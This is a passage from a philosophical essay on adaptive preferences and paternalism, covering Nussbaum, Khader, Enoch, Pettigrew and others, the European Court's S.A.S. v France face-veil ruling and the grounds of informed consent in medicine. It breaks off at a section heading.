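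Nussbaum does not think information alone explains why such programmes are good. She considers videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to widen its members' sense of what they could do. If the videos had taught women to hide at home all day, or that their bodies were made for beating, nobody would call the resulting preferences an improvement. We approve of the videos because we already think self-respect and earning a living are good for people. So she identifies adaptive preferences by what people want or don't want. In deciding what governments should provide, she gives no weight to a habitual preference against an item on the list, but she does give weight to an equally habitual preference for it.

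### Khader's definition

Khader thought accounts like Nussbaum's made poor women look like mere victims of their cultures. In her 2011 book she calls the troubling preferences "inappropriately adaptive" and defines them by three conditions, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes:

1. The preference is "inconsistent with basic flourishing".
2. The person formed it "under conditions nonconducive to basic flourishing".
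3. "We believe people might be persuaded to transform" it once they have examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

Khader's condition about flourishing makes her a perfectionist, but she keeps the idea vague and minimal so that people from very different cultures can accept it. It rules out going hungry but presumably allows living plainly in a convent.

The condition about circumstances excludes, for example, a rich man who starves himself for a political cause. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions *cause* the preference, because that would again portray the person as a mere product of her surroundings. But without a causal requirement, a poor monk who fasts purely out of devotion might meet the first two conditions, so only the third can exclude him.

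The condition about persuasion makes the diagnosis a prediction that the person could be persuaded to change her preference. Suppose the hungry woman had plenty of food, faced no penalty for eating it, thought the matter over, and still ate too little. Khader would then have to conclude that her preference had not been inappropriately adaptive. An outsider therefore cannot be sure of the diagnosis at the start, and will make it too often if he overestimates his ability to persuade.

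### From suspicion to discussion

Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. A practitioner, such as an aid worker, starts with the minimal idea of flourishing. When someone's choices seem to conflict with it, the practitioner has a reason to look more closely. Khader describes three mistakes that practitioners have to avoid.

Someone who judges that a woman has adapted to deprivation may treat her lack of options as a fact about her psychology, which Khader calls *psychologizing the structural*. The woman's choice shows only how she ranks the options she has.

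She may also overlook a trade-off that other people have forced on the woman. Khader's example is a wife who has unprotected sex despite the danger of HIV because refusing would anger her husband, and she relies on him for income and physical safety. The wife still cares about her health, but she is giving up one part of her well-being to protect another.

Finally, the practitioner may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

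If the suspicion remains, the practitioner works out with the people concerned what flourishing would mean for them and what prevents it. They may find that the choice is rational in the circumstances, in which case Khader would change the circumstances rather than the preference. The review raises the reasonable question of why anyone should call such a preference adaptive if nothing is wrong with it.

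A practitioner would want to know what would happen if the hungry woman ate more. Her husband might hit her, her neighbours might despise her, or she might be counting on well-fed sons to support her in old age. Khader thinks that people with adaptive preferences usually fail to want their own good in some respects but not others, and that practitioners should look for signs of resistance to build on. A woman who eats last might still hide money from her husband or insist on keeping her daughters in school.

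### Khader on autonomy

Khader denies that these preferences show a lack of autonomy. Khader considers three theories that define autonomy by how a person forms or holds her preferences, and finds each one implausible, unsuitable for development work, or morally objectionable. Other theories define autonomy partly by what a person values. Khader objects that aid workers who relied on them would end up encouraging people to abandon their whole system of values.

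The review objects that even if it may be wrong or useless to tell a woman to give up part of her culture, it doesn't follow that her preference is autonomous. This seems right, since a claim can be true even if acting on it would do harm. But Khader doesn't need to show that the preference is autonomous. The wife who risks HIV is reasoning well about a terrible choice, so an aid worker who assumed that she couldn't think for herself would be wrong about her on any account of autonomy. And if Khader can explain what is wrong with a preference by pointing to the harm it does, the aid worker can decide whether to help without a theory of autonomy.

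### The best of a bad set of options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks that Nussbaum's examples hardly ever involve adaptive preferences. She distinguishes desires, which are cravings that hurt when unsatisfied, from preferences, which are dispositions to choose one thing over another given the relevant information. The fox in the fable stopped craving the grapes, but he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach, so he preferred them all along. Similarly, Jayamma, one of Nussbaum's examples, would have taken a better job if offered one. She saw what happened to women like her, concluded that she had no chance, and spared herself the misery of brooding over it.

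Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum met, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber sets out her preferences, from best to worst:

1. a home and basic necessities, with no beatings;
2. a home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings;
3. no home or necessities, and no beatings.

Vasanti believed that the best option was unavailable because, by custom, her parents' family would not take her back. In fact they did, and she left her husband. Her information had changed, but her preferences had not. Baber thinks the same is true of the women in Andhra Pradesh, since it is hard to imagine them saying before the programme that they liked dirty water.

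Baber thinks genuine adaptation looks different from the behavior of Nussbaum's women. In 1973 a robber held several employees hostage in a Stockholm bank. They became attached to him and his accomplice, and one hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with them. She later said her values had changed. The hostages turned down help, whereas Nussbaum's women took opportunities as soon as they believed the opportunities were real.

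This is a good objection to Nussbaum's use of these women. It is weaker against Khader, who warns practitioners against the same mistake. Baber and Khader disagree about how many cases remain once that mistake is corrected, and Baber expects very few.

Attitudes to wife-beating are a harder case for Baber. She cites a survey in which 96 per cent of women in Rwanda said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, but she suspects that many respondents were describing the local rules, not approving of them. She adds that approval can fall quickly. The share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013 in Nigeria, and from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period in Benin. Education beyond primary school and household wealth were the best predictors of rejecting it, which fits her view that women change their answers when they learn that people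 elsewhere live differently.

But Baber can say that these women preferred equality all along only because she counts what they *would* choose if they knew about other moral codes as a preference. By that standard, someone can prefer a way of life she has never thought of. Baber accuses Nussbaum of speculating about what goes on in Jayamma's head, but her own claim about what a woman would choose with full information can be just as speculative. It also concerns a hypothetical choice, which on Enoch's account is irrelevant to a person's sovereignty.

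The hungry woman fits Baber's pattern less well than Vasanti does. Her household has enough food, so scarcity does not force her to go without. Baber would look for some other bad consequence she would face if she ate more. If there is none and she still refuses a full plate, she is more like the hostages.

### Is adaptation the problem?

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner distinguishes the good ones from the bad by whether the person approves of them on reflection. Suppose a pianist loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching. If she considers her new preference and approves of it, the accident that led to it is no reason for her to give it up.

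This is convincing about the pianist. But deprivation can shape a person's appraisal of her preference as well as the preference itself. The hungry woman approves of eating less, and in Enoch's version no part of her disagrees, so she appears to pass Bruckner's test. Some readers will take that as a reason to respect her choice, and others as a reason to reject the test.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further, arguing that if typical adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. One reason to think so comes from comparing the hungry woman with a woman who grew up with plenty of food and later joined a sect that demands the same diet. If going hungry is equally bad for both, it is bad because of what hunger does to people. If the first woman's preference still seems worse, that may be because she was ignorant of alternatives, or afraid, or because her family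 treated her unjustly. These would be objectionable even if she had never adapted.

Eftekhari replies in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* that some adaptive preferences involve an error of reasoning in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. For instance, a worker might once have wanted "a good job", meaning one with fair pay. After years at the kiln she says she has a good job, but now means only that it is close to home. She states her reason in the same words as before and doesn't notice that it no longer supports the same conclusion.

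People surely do this, and it would explain what is wrong with the fox better than his adaptation alone does. But Dorsey could answer that the problem is then the error, which people also make without adapting to anything. The reply also doesn't apply to a woman who does not confuse her meanings and simply cares more about her sons' meals than her own. Adaptation is probably best treated as a warning sign. When someone has had few options, her contentment is weaker evidence that she is doing well, as Sen argued, but one still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

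Adaptation may change what is good for a person. Rosa Terlazzo has argued that once an experience has transformed someone, the life she has adapted to can now be better for her than the alternative, even if a different experience would have been better for her beforehand. A woman of sixty who has built her friendships and self-respect around feeding her family might lose more than she gained by giving up the custom, while her granddaughter, who has not yet built a life around it, might gain a great deal. If so, outsiders have a stronger reason to change what girls grow up with than to change how their grandmothers live.

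### Two kinds of respect

Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum gives people *primary recognition respect* but not *secondary recognition respect*. Primary recognition respect requires letting people live by their own convictions. Nussbaum grants this because she wants governments to provide capabilities without making anyone use them. For example, a government must make sure that a religious woman has enough food, but she may still fast. Secondary recognition respect requires treating people as authorities on their own good. A state denies people this respect when it declares that certain goods make a life fully human, because it tells citizens who sincerely reject one of those goods that they are wrong about their own lives.

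Nussbaum later presented her list of capabilities as one that citizens with different ideas of a good life could all accept for political purposes. Terlazzo thinks her treatment of adaptive preferences did not keep up with that change. Nussbaum holds that having a capability takes more than outside resources. To be able to read, for example, a person needs to have learned how as well as to have books. Terlazzo points out that many items on the list also seem to require a person to value something. Someone brought up to think only of herself can hardly have the capability to care about others until she sees some point in caring. Nussbaum doesn't say this outright, but Terlazzo thinks her view implies it, and that a person who doesn't value an item on the list may therefore count as lacking the capability for it.

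Two women might both believe that girls should not go to school. The first went to school because everyone around her did, while the second grew up where girls stayed at home. If only deprived people can have adaptive preferences, the state can accept the first woman's opinion as her own. The second woman's opinion would remain adaptive until she changed it, even if she had since attended school and thought about the question for years, and she could never become an authority on what the deprivation did to her.

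This is a serious objection to Nussbaum as Terlazzo reads her. Khader's definition largely avoids it, because a preference that survives reflection and better conditions no longer counts as inappropriately adaptive. But Khader would still think the preference bad for the woman, so Terlazzo's complaint about secondary respect applies to Khader too.

Terlazzo suggests counting a preference as adaptive when the person would be very unlikely to hold it after careful reflection in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could then point to things that often keep people from thinking freely, such as hunger or fear, without implying that anyone who rejects an item is mistaken. But someone still has to decide which circumstances are better, and will probably appeal to some idea of what is good for people. Whether states should always avoid such judgments is also unclear. Terlazzo's example of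 a state declaring a moral truth is the American Declaration of Independence's statement that all men are created equal, which few people would want to withdraw out of respect for those who disagree. She allows that the duty of secondary respect may be only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it.

### Disabled people who like their lives

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's approach wrongly dismisses what many disabled people say about their own lives. Nussbaum counts the use of the senses as a central capability, so when a blind or deaf person says that her life is going well, Nussbaum seems to have to treat her satisfaction as a way of coping with tragedy. Barnes would distrust a preference only when something external, such as injustice, has shaped it, and she regards disability as a fact about who a person is, like sex or sexuality.

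Begon agrees that dismissing these people's preferences would be insulting but thinks Barnes misdescribes their situation. A blind person who explores the world by touch is using her senses. Deaf people who cannot find work often lack a central capability, but usually because employers and schools cater only to people who can hear, so they can value being deaf without valuing their exclusion.

Begon also separates two things that people mean by "adaptive". A preference may be a poor guide to the person's own interests, or it may be a poor guide to what justice entitles her to. Her examples fit into a table:

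| | Poor guide to her interests | Good guide to her interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor guide to what justice requires** | a hostage who doesn't want to be freed | a widow who accepts hunger so that her children can eat |
| **Not a problem for justice** | the fox, who has no right to the grapes | someone who wants to be well fed |

The widow may care more about her children than about her own health, or need them to look after her later, so she may be judging her interests correctly given her options. But it would be absurd for a government to conclude that widows are entitled to less health care. Begon can therefore ignore the widow's contentment when deciding who should get a doctor, without calling the widow irrational.

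Begon decides whose preferences are unreliable about justice by asking whether people *had* a central capability when they formed the preference, not whether they value it. This avoids a circularity in Nussbaum's method, which consults only people with reliable preferences about which capabilities belong on the central list, but judges their reliability by whether they already accept that list. Begon's test would include most of the disabled people Barnes discusses among those consulted, as long as society has not excluded them.

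Severe paralysis and chronic pain are different, because Begon thinks they deprive people of central capabilities whatever society does. If a severely paralysed person said that mobility is not essential to a good life, Begon would still keep mobility on the list. She adds that few people in this position hold such a view, and that it may still be a good guide to their own interests. But her rule is one-sided, because it discounts the views of paralysed people on the grounds that they have never had mobility, or no longer have it, yet accepts the views of people who have never lived without it. Both groups have experienced only part of what they are judging, and someone who became paralysed at thirty has experienced more of it than most people.

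### What outsiders may do

These theories most firmly support distrusting reports of satisfaction. A health service that examines widows instead of asking whether they feel well doesn't restrict anyone's liberty, so it isn't acting paternalistically. But officials who get used to discounting poor women's reports of contentment may also discount their complaints.

Baber agrees with Nussbaum and Khader that outsiders can also add options. Clean water helps the women of Andhra Pradesh whether they had adapted to dirty water or merely given up hope of anything better. But new options can make things worse. Khader criticises programmes that make small loans to poor women, because the women may earn more and then lose the money to their husbands or suffer more violence at home. The review answers that such programmes should both raise women's incomes and reduce the violence.

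Persuasion requires more confidence because the persuader must have some view of what the other person should want. Terlazzo's objection matters most when the persuader is a state that has already decided which answer is correct.

Almost none of this supports coercion. Begon notes that most capability theorists think forcing people to use their capabilities either backfires or violates their autonomy unacceptably, though she suspects Nussbaum may sometimes be committed to doing so. Khader relies on joint discussion to answer the charge of paternalism, but admits that this doesn't help with someone who really does not want to flourish. The review suggests Khader could say that such a person harms others by helping to sustain an oppressive custom. The hungry woman, for example, might be teaching her daughters to eat last. But stopping her for their sake would not be paternalism, and it would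 put the burden of changing the custom on the person in the household with the least power.

Force also fits badly with Khader's definition, which depends on what the woman would come to think after discussion and in better conditions. An agency that makes her eat under supervision will never learn what she would think. Suppose it instead brings more than enough food, makes sure that nobody punishes her for eating it, and talks with her for as long as she likes. If she still goes hungry and gives her share to her sons, Khader's diagnosis no longer applies, and anyone who wants to make her eat for her own good will need a hard paternalist argument.

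## The view that injustice weakens the consent it shapes

Khader objects to the hungry woman's preference because hunger is bad for her, while Enoch objects to how she came to have it. His objection would hold even if eating less were good for her, because he doubts that her approval has the authority that approval usually has. He therefore has to say when a preference is a person's own. Other philosophers had proposed tests for this, but his version of the woman, who approves of going hungry without reservation, is a difficult case for most of them.

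### Five tests of whether a preference is one's own

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. When he lights it, he acts on a desire he disowns, so the act is less his own than it would be if he were happy to be a smoker. In the same way, a hungry woman's deference to her husband would be less her own if she wished she could stop deferring. But the woman in Enoch's example has no wish to be rid of her preference, so by this test it counts as her own.

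Pettigrew describes how oppression could produce such harmony among a person's preferences. In his example, a gay man grows up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality, and he comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. The community also restricts what sort of person he may be, so he comes to want to have this preference, and the same happens at each higher level. Frankfurt could reply that if no part of the man objects, there is no self left for the preference to violate. Enoch finds this reply too depressing to accept unless every alternative fails.

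John Christman's early version of the test looks at the history of a preference. Roughly, a preference is mine if, after thinking about how I came to have it, I would accept that process. But the hungry woman can think about her childhood and conclude that her mother raised her well. Christman comes close to granting that such a person is autonomous, and has written that autonomy is compatible with oppression. His reason is political, since he wants a definition that people can use without first agreeing about morality. Enoch replies that neutrality may be useful in politics but does not help us find out whether a preference is really someone's own.

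Anita Superson restricts what an autonomous person can want, although she treats the restrictions as demands of rationality, not morality. Enoch agrees with the verdict that such a test of content gives on the hungry woman, but he thinks it gives the wrong reason. Suppose a woman lives where wives are not expected to eat less, and she does so purely out of love for her husband. Her choice may be unwise, but it seems to be her own. Pettigrew makes a similar point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. If a man in a fairly equal society had arrived at the same self-denial by reflection, Pettigrew suspects that we would find him strange but almost admirable. A test of content is also too easy to pass, because a good preference would pass even if somebody had used unjust means to replace a bad one with it.

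Colburn is concerned with covert influences, which work only while the person is unaware of them. The woman who eats last knows that her mother taught her the custom and that the neighbours would talk if she broke it, and knowing this does not change what she wants. She therefore passes Colburn's test, unless some other influence on her was covert.

In a 2016 article, Terlazzo asked whether the person had good enough options when she formed the preference. This test does better, because the hungry woman probably had very few. But a drought can leave people with poor options without anyone being wronged, and people who are treated unjustly can still have good options. Suppose the woman's parents were rich and would have let her study or move away, but from her infancy they praised her for leaving food and her brothers for finishing it. She had plenty of options, yet her parents' unfairness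 still gave her the preference. Enoch says he follows Terlazzo in morally judging the process that formed the preference instead of the preference itself. Unlike Terlazzo, he looks for injustice among the causes.

### Enoch's criterion

Enoch proposes that a person's preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violated their rights shaped it in the appropriate way. He leaves room for other ways autonomy can fail, such as inner conflict or false beliefs. The person's endorsement does not by itself make the preference fully autonomous, and may only show how deeply oppression has shaped them.

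The criterion applies only if the injustice changed what the person prefers. A woman who eats little because her husband would beat her for eating more still prefers to eat more if she can do so safely. She has adapted, in Enoch's sense, only if she would leave the food even when eating it would have no bad consequences for her. Baber expects such women to be rare.

Enoch contrasts the hungry woman with a teenager who longs to compose great music, discovers that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy. In time she would choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. Enoch thinks there is often something irrational about such a change. The pain of wanting the impossible has no bearing on which career is better, just as an offer of money for believing that the number of stars is even is no evidence that it is. Still, nobody wronged her, and the preference is her own, so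 a friend who takes her instruments with her permission does not steal them. If someone had lied to her about her prospects as a musician, her permission might not have its full force.

The phrase "in the appropriate way" is meant to exclude cases like this one. A kidnapper keeps a man for years in a room with a piano and little else. The man comes to love playing and continues after his release. He would never have had this preference without the injustice, yet it seems fully his. Enoch's explanation is that the injustice is incidental, since a long but fair quarantine in the same room would have had the same effect. The hungry woman's preference, by contrast, mirrors the rule that wrongs her, that a woman's hunger matters less than a man's appetite. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly what makes a causal chain appropriate and relies on our recognising the deviant ones, so less clear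 cases depend a good deal on intuition.

On this view, autonomy comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice that shaped it, and the more that injustice outweighed its other causes. If the woman's devotion to her sons would have led her to eat less even without the injustice, her preference may still be autonomous. A demanding theory of justice implies that injustice has shaped many preferences, including those of fairly fortunate people. Enoch accepts this, but says it is a worry about politics, and perhaps the human condition, rather than his theory.

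A person can also make such a preference her own later. Enoch leaves the details open, but suggests that she may have to understand what the injustice did to her and then endorse the preference. Her motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. Without that condition, the hungry woman's approval of her upbringing would be enough, and the criterion would add little to Christman's test. But the condition is hard to meet for someone whose values all come from the same unjust upbringing, since she has no values formed independently of it by which to judge them. Terlazzo objected that on Nussbaum's view a deprived woman could never become an authority on what deprivation had done to her, and Enoch's critics can fairly ask whether his view leaves her much better off.

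### The "dangerous conclusion"

Enoch applies his criterion to nonalienation, the part of autonomy that consists in living by one's own deep commitments. If the woman has a commitment only because other people wronged her, the commitment is not her own. Nonalienation then gives outsiders no reason, or much less reason, to leave her choice alone. Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous but accepts it.

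Enoch supports this claim by comparing interfering with helping. People have some reason to help a friend with a project, even a slightly foolish one, because this helps him write his own life story. That reason looks weaker if the friend wants the project only because of injustices he suffered. This is plausible, but I may decline to help with many projects that I have no right to obstruct. Enoch concedes that the comparison supports his conclusion without entailing it.

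The injustice behind her preference weakens one objection to interfering, but it is not itself a reason to interfere. She also keeps her sovereignty, because what she eats is still her decision. Suppose sovereignty gives outsiders a reason of strength 6 to leave her alone, and nonalienation would normally add 4. If injustice cancels three quarters of the 4, the total falls from 10 to 7. An outsider with a reason of strength 8 for making her eat would then be justified, though he would not have been before. With a reason of strength 5, he would still have to leave her alone. If going hungry did her no harm, he would have no reason to make her eat.

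This puts her in much the same position as Bob. His refusal also relies mainly on sovereignty, and nearly everyone thinks his doctor should respect it. If sovereignty is enough to protect him from surgery, it should do a lot to protect her from supervised meals. The conclusion matters most when someone claims special protection for a way of life, as when a patient refuses treatment because of her faith. Enoch's 2020 article does not settle how much weight sovereignty has once that extra claim is gone.

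Someone who merely picks the best of several bad options keeps her full protection from paternalism. Enoch thinks her choice may even have the value of autonomy, since she actively chooses the least bad option rather than simply ending up with it. In practice, outsiders will struggle to tell her apart from someone who has adapted, and Enoch warns that the inquiry needed to find out may itself be morally unacceptable. An aid worker would have to question her about her marriage and childhood, and might still misjudge her. Governments also have to live at peace with communities that deny there was any injustice. Enoch would rather governments acted earlier, since by the time a woman is deciding whether to starve herself, the state has already failed to give her decent options.

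### Agreeing to one thing rather than another

Even fully valid consent may cover less than it seems to. Enoch argues that people who consent to one option over another do not thereby consent to the set of options they had to choose from. Mill's Mormon wife may agree to be a third wife rather than stay single and despised, without agreeing to live in a community that offers her nothing better. Nobody can therefore use her consent to the marriage to defend the community.

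Enoch (2024) develops the idea further in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, starting from a puzzle about threats. Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy up. In one case, Badguy demands money and Goodguy pays him. In another, Goodguy pays a bodyguard for protection instead. Badguy's threat caused both payments, but only the bodyguard may keep the money. If coercion simply cancelled consent, it would be hard to see why it should matter who gets paid.

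Enoch solves the puzzle by asking what Goodguy was entitled to from each of the other two. Badguy owed it to Goodguy to leave him in peace. Whether Goodguy consented with respect to Badguy therefore depends on whether he agreed to pay rather than keep both his money and his safety, and he never agreed to that. The bodyguard, however, did not owe Goodguy freedom from Badguy's threat, so Goodguy's consent with respect to him requires only that he agreed to pay rather than go unprotected, which he did. The answer changes if the bodyguard is in league with Badguy, because Goodguy is then entitled to have both of them stop the threat.

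This view helps explain the case of a hungry woman whose husband would hit her for eating more. She agrees to go hungry to avoid a beating. Her husband owes her a meal without a beating, so he cannot use her agreement as an excuse. A neighbour who buys the rice she leaves, knowing nothing of the threats, has done nothing wrong, since he didn't owe her a safe marriage. If he learns about the threats, he may owe her more than the price of the rice. In one of Enoch's variations, Badguy forces Goodguy to pay a bystander. A bystander who knows about the threat should keep the money safe for Goodguy and return it when the danger is over.

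The distinction also allows the theory to recognize consent in ordinary agreements. Almost everyone makes agreements against an unjust background, and very little consent would survive if any background injustice cancelled it. But contrastive consent does not replace the 2020 criterion. Goodguy always preferred losing money to being beaten, so Badguy's threat gave him a reason to act on that preference but did not create it. For a woman who would choose hunger even over a free and safe meal, there is no better option that she would prefer to hunger, so the origin of her preference matters again.

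### The activist and the well-raised women

Pettigrew's 2024 reply to Enoch begins with an example of a preference that seems autonomous even though oppression shaped it. A gay man in a violently homophobic society has always valued self-sufficiency. He realises that he cannot end street attacks and police intimidation on his own, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value working with them, and it becomes one of the things that give his life meaning. Now he would choose to defeat homophobia with his friends even if he could do it alone. He adapted his preference because oppression left him no way to succeed alone, but Pettigrew hesitates to call his choices nonautonomous.

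Enoch could treat the activist like the pianist, but the comparison is strained. Any long stay in that room would have taught the prisoner to love the piano, whereas the activist came to value solidarity because the injustice was too great for one man to fight. A better reply is that the activist has made the preference his own, since he knows he is oppressed and has had years to consider what the struggle has done to him. But the hungry woman may have considered her life for just as long, so Enoch needs to explain why the activist's endorsement counts and hers does not.

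Pettigrew's other case is a society that believes men are born wise, and so never corrects boys. It raises girls roughly as good parents raise children now, giving them plenty of freedom but criticizing them when they are selfish or cruel. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society is unjust to the women, but it would be odd to say that their decency is not their own. This case is less of a problem for Enoch. The society wrongs women by thinking them inferior, but scolding a girl for cruelty does not wrong her, and the scolding is what shaped her values.

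Pettigrew also thinks the account may be circular. He imagines a society that gives women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest. Women become moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, and everyone gets what they have learned to want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way, since a society seems less oppressive if it satisfies people's genuine preferences than if it satisfies preferences it has implanted. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew therefore thinks there may be no fact of the matter for outsiders to discover.

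Enoch foresaw one version of this problem. He says that the injustice must not consist in the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain, and that we can often rely on clear injustices without a complete theory of justice. This reply works for the hungry woman if her family punished her as a girl for asking for food, because the punishment wronged her before she had the preference, whatever she came to want later. It doesn't work for Pettigrew's mild society, where nobody punishes anyone and the only possible injustice is the roles themselves. Enoch needs a standard of justice there that doesn't depend on what the women now want, and people who disagree about such societies are likely to disagree about the standard too.

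### Holt's second child

On the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew agrees that unjust social pressure can make consent less effective, but argues that whether it does depends on how the pressure produced the preference.

Holt has never wanted children. Their society punishes childless people through stigma and material penalties, and their partner adds to the pressure. Holt agrees to have a child to make this stop, still not wanting one. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull, as a way of forming a bond, and correcting the child less as bossing someone around and more as helping the child discover who they are. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have formed the preference behind it without the injustice.

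He compares Holt with a mother-in-law in an example by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. The mother-in-law at first thinks her son's wife unpolished and undignified, but by reflecting on her more carefully comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Holt and the mother-in-law both changed their minds by paying attention to the thing they were judging.

Pettigrew contrasts this with two other mechanisms. Someone whose family punished her for wanting anything for herself may protect herself by becoming sincerely self-denying, because a person who really has the approved desires won't slip up. If she then offers a visitor an ornament, he does wrong to take it, though less wrong than if he had threatened her. The patient who consents to risky surgery has no other view to compare with the one her society taught her. On Pettigrew's account, threats leave a person little room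 to decide what to want, and a one-sided education leaves her without the resources to decide well. Being forced to spend time with a child leaves Holt with more room to decide and more resources for deciding well.

This explains the activist better than Enoch's criterion does, since he learned what was good about the work by doing it beside his friends. It also means that the consent of two hungry women with the same preference and the same unjust upbringing could differ in authority. One woman's consent is suspect because she learned as a girl to stop wanting food so that nobody would hit her for taking it. The other's may not be, because although she began to eat less under pressure, over years of feeding her sons she came to care about their meals for her own reasons.

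But attention does not always leave people free. The hostages in Stockholm had little to attend to except their captors, and they came to see good in them too. Pettigrew can say that fear left the hostages too little room to make up their own minds, but Holt also faces the penalties for childlessness. Pettigrew needs to say how much pressure is compatible with free attention. The case of the second hungry woman raises a further difficulty, because she has attended closely to her sons' meals but may never have had the chance to find out what being well fed is like.

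### The face-veil ban

A version of this dispute reached the European Court of Human Rights in *S.A.S. v. France* (2014). In 2010 France had made it an offence to conceal one's face in public places, punishable by a fine of up to 150 euros, a citizenship course, or both. A parliamentary commission had wanted to "release women from the subservience of the full-face veil", which it estimated about 1,900 women wore. The woman who challenged the law, a French citizen born in 1990, said that neither her husband nor anyone else in her family pressed her to cover her face. She wore the veil depending on her spiritual feelings, often left it off to see friends or a doctor, and was willing to show her face for identity checks.

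The government argued, among other things, that the ban protected equality between men and women. It added that punishing only those who forced women to cover would not work, because victims might not report them and coercion could be "diffuse". This resembles Enoch's concern, since diffuse pressure could shape what a woman wants without anyone ordering her to do anything. The applicant replied that the government was ignoring the motives of women who had chosen the veil, and called its attitude paternalistic.

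The Court accepted that a state may ban forcing women to cover their faces. But it held that a state cannot invoke gender equality to ban a practice that women such as the applicant defend, unless one supposes that people may be protected "from the exercise of their own fundamental rights and freedoms". It also held that human dignity cannot justify a blanket ban, although the Conseil d'État had accepted dignity as a reason to stop Wackenheim's shows.

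This was a change of direction. In its earlier headscarf cases, *Dahlab* and *Leyla Şahin*, the Court had called the headscarf "hard to square with the principle of gender equality", as Strasbourg Observers (2014), a blog about the Court, notes. In *Gender Equality and the Scope of Religious Freedom*, Trispiotis also sees a significant shift. The legal scholar Frances Raday disapproves of the change. In *Professor Frances Raday Comments on SAS v France*, she points out that the full veil restricts a woman's field of vision and shuts her out of work that requires people to see her face. These are serious disadvantages, but they show at most that the veil is bad for the women who wear it, not that the applicant's choice wasn't her own.

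Enoch's criterion would require evidence that injustice had shaped the applicant's own preference. The question is reasonable in her case, because she was born in Pakistan into a tradition in which women customarily veil. But the commission found that one in four of the women who wore the veil were converts to Islam, who are unlikely to have been brought up to wear it. In a survey of 32 wearers that the Open Society Foundations submitted, none reported coercion and many had gone against their families' wishes. The government fairly objected that the sample was small and that the researchers had found the women through one another. Still, it offered no better evidence about how women had come to want the veil, and a blanket ban applies to all of them, however they came to want it. Even if injustice had shaped the applicant's preference, Enoch could agree with the Court about equality, because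 how she dresses would still be her decision.

The Court still ruled against her, upholding the ban by fifteen votes to two. It held that the ban protected "living together", because a covered face puts up a barrier against other people in shared spaces. It conceded that the ban might isolate women who had chosen the veil and restrict their autonomy. The dissenting judges replied that nobody has a right to make contact with strangers who don't want it. On the Court's account, the ban was not paternalistic because the accepted reason for it concerned other people, but the applicant still could not wear the veil in the street.

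The Court followed the same reasoning in 2017, when it upheld Belgium's ban in *Belcacemi and Oussar* and *Dakir*. The UN Human Rights Committee, which had rejected Wackenheim's complaint, took the opposite view of the French law in *Yaker* and *Hebbadj* in 2018. It found "living together" too vague to justify the ban, and thought a measure supposed to protect veiled women might confine them to their homes. Unlike the Court's judgments, its findings do not bind states, and France kept the law. Switzerland's national ban took effect in 2025, after voters approved it in a referendum.

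The French law also makes it a crime to force someone to cover her face, which is the part that deals directly with injustice towards women. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which intervened against the ban, reports in *SAS v France* that this part had led to one conviction, while the law's sanctions had fallen overwhelmingly on women.

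## Informed consent in medicine and decisions that doctors think mistaken

The French ban applied to every woman who covered her face in public, whatever her reasons, whereas doctors deal with one patient at a time and can ask for her reasons. Outside the special rules for treating mental disorder, English law forbids doctors to treat a competent adult against her will for her own good, even to save her life. If she is not competent, they may treat her in her best interests, so her right to refuse depends on whether she counts as competent. If making a bad enough choice showed that a patient was incompetent, doctors could overrule any such choice without having to call it hard paternalism.

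### What makes consent informed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient gives informed consent when she is competent, her doctors have told her what she needs to know, she understands it, and she agrees voluntarily. Without such consent, doctors normally may not do anything substantial to an adult's body, even if they all recommend it and she agreed to it last week.

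One reason for this rule is that it protects patients' welfare. Mill's argument that people know their own interests best applies here, since medical training teaches doctors little about a patient's other interests. The rule also guards against careless doctors and overambitious researchers. But this reason fails when everyone who knows the patient thinks the treatment would be best for her, and she thought so too until yesterday.

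Since the 1970s most writers have preferred a second rationale for requiring consent, respect for patients' autonomy. This explains why doctors must not give blood to a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses it, although the blood might save her. It does not explain why doctors must also respect some uninformed refusals. Suppose a man misunderstands a simple medical fact and so refuses a safe, urgent operation that would prevent a moderate disability, and there is no time to correct him. On the usual view his decision is too uninformed to be autonomous, yet doctors may not strap him down and operate.

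The entry offers several explanations. Feinberg's principle might allow doctors to force the operation on the man, in which case current practice is too strict. Or he may have the final say over his body even when he is badly informed, which is how Enoch understands sovereignty. Or refusing an intrusion into one's body may have to meet a lower standard to be valid than consenting to one. This fits another of the entry's examples. A doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without his consent wrongs him seriously, while a doctor who studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk hardly wrongs him at all, although neither interferes much with his plans.

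### What doctors have to tell patients

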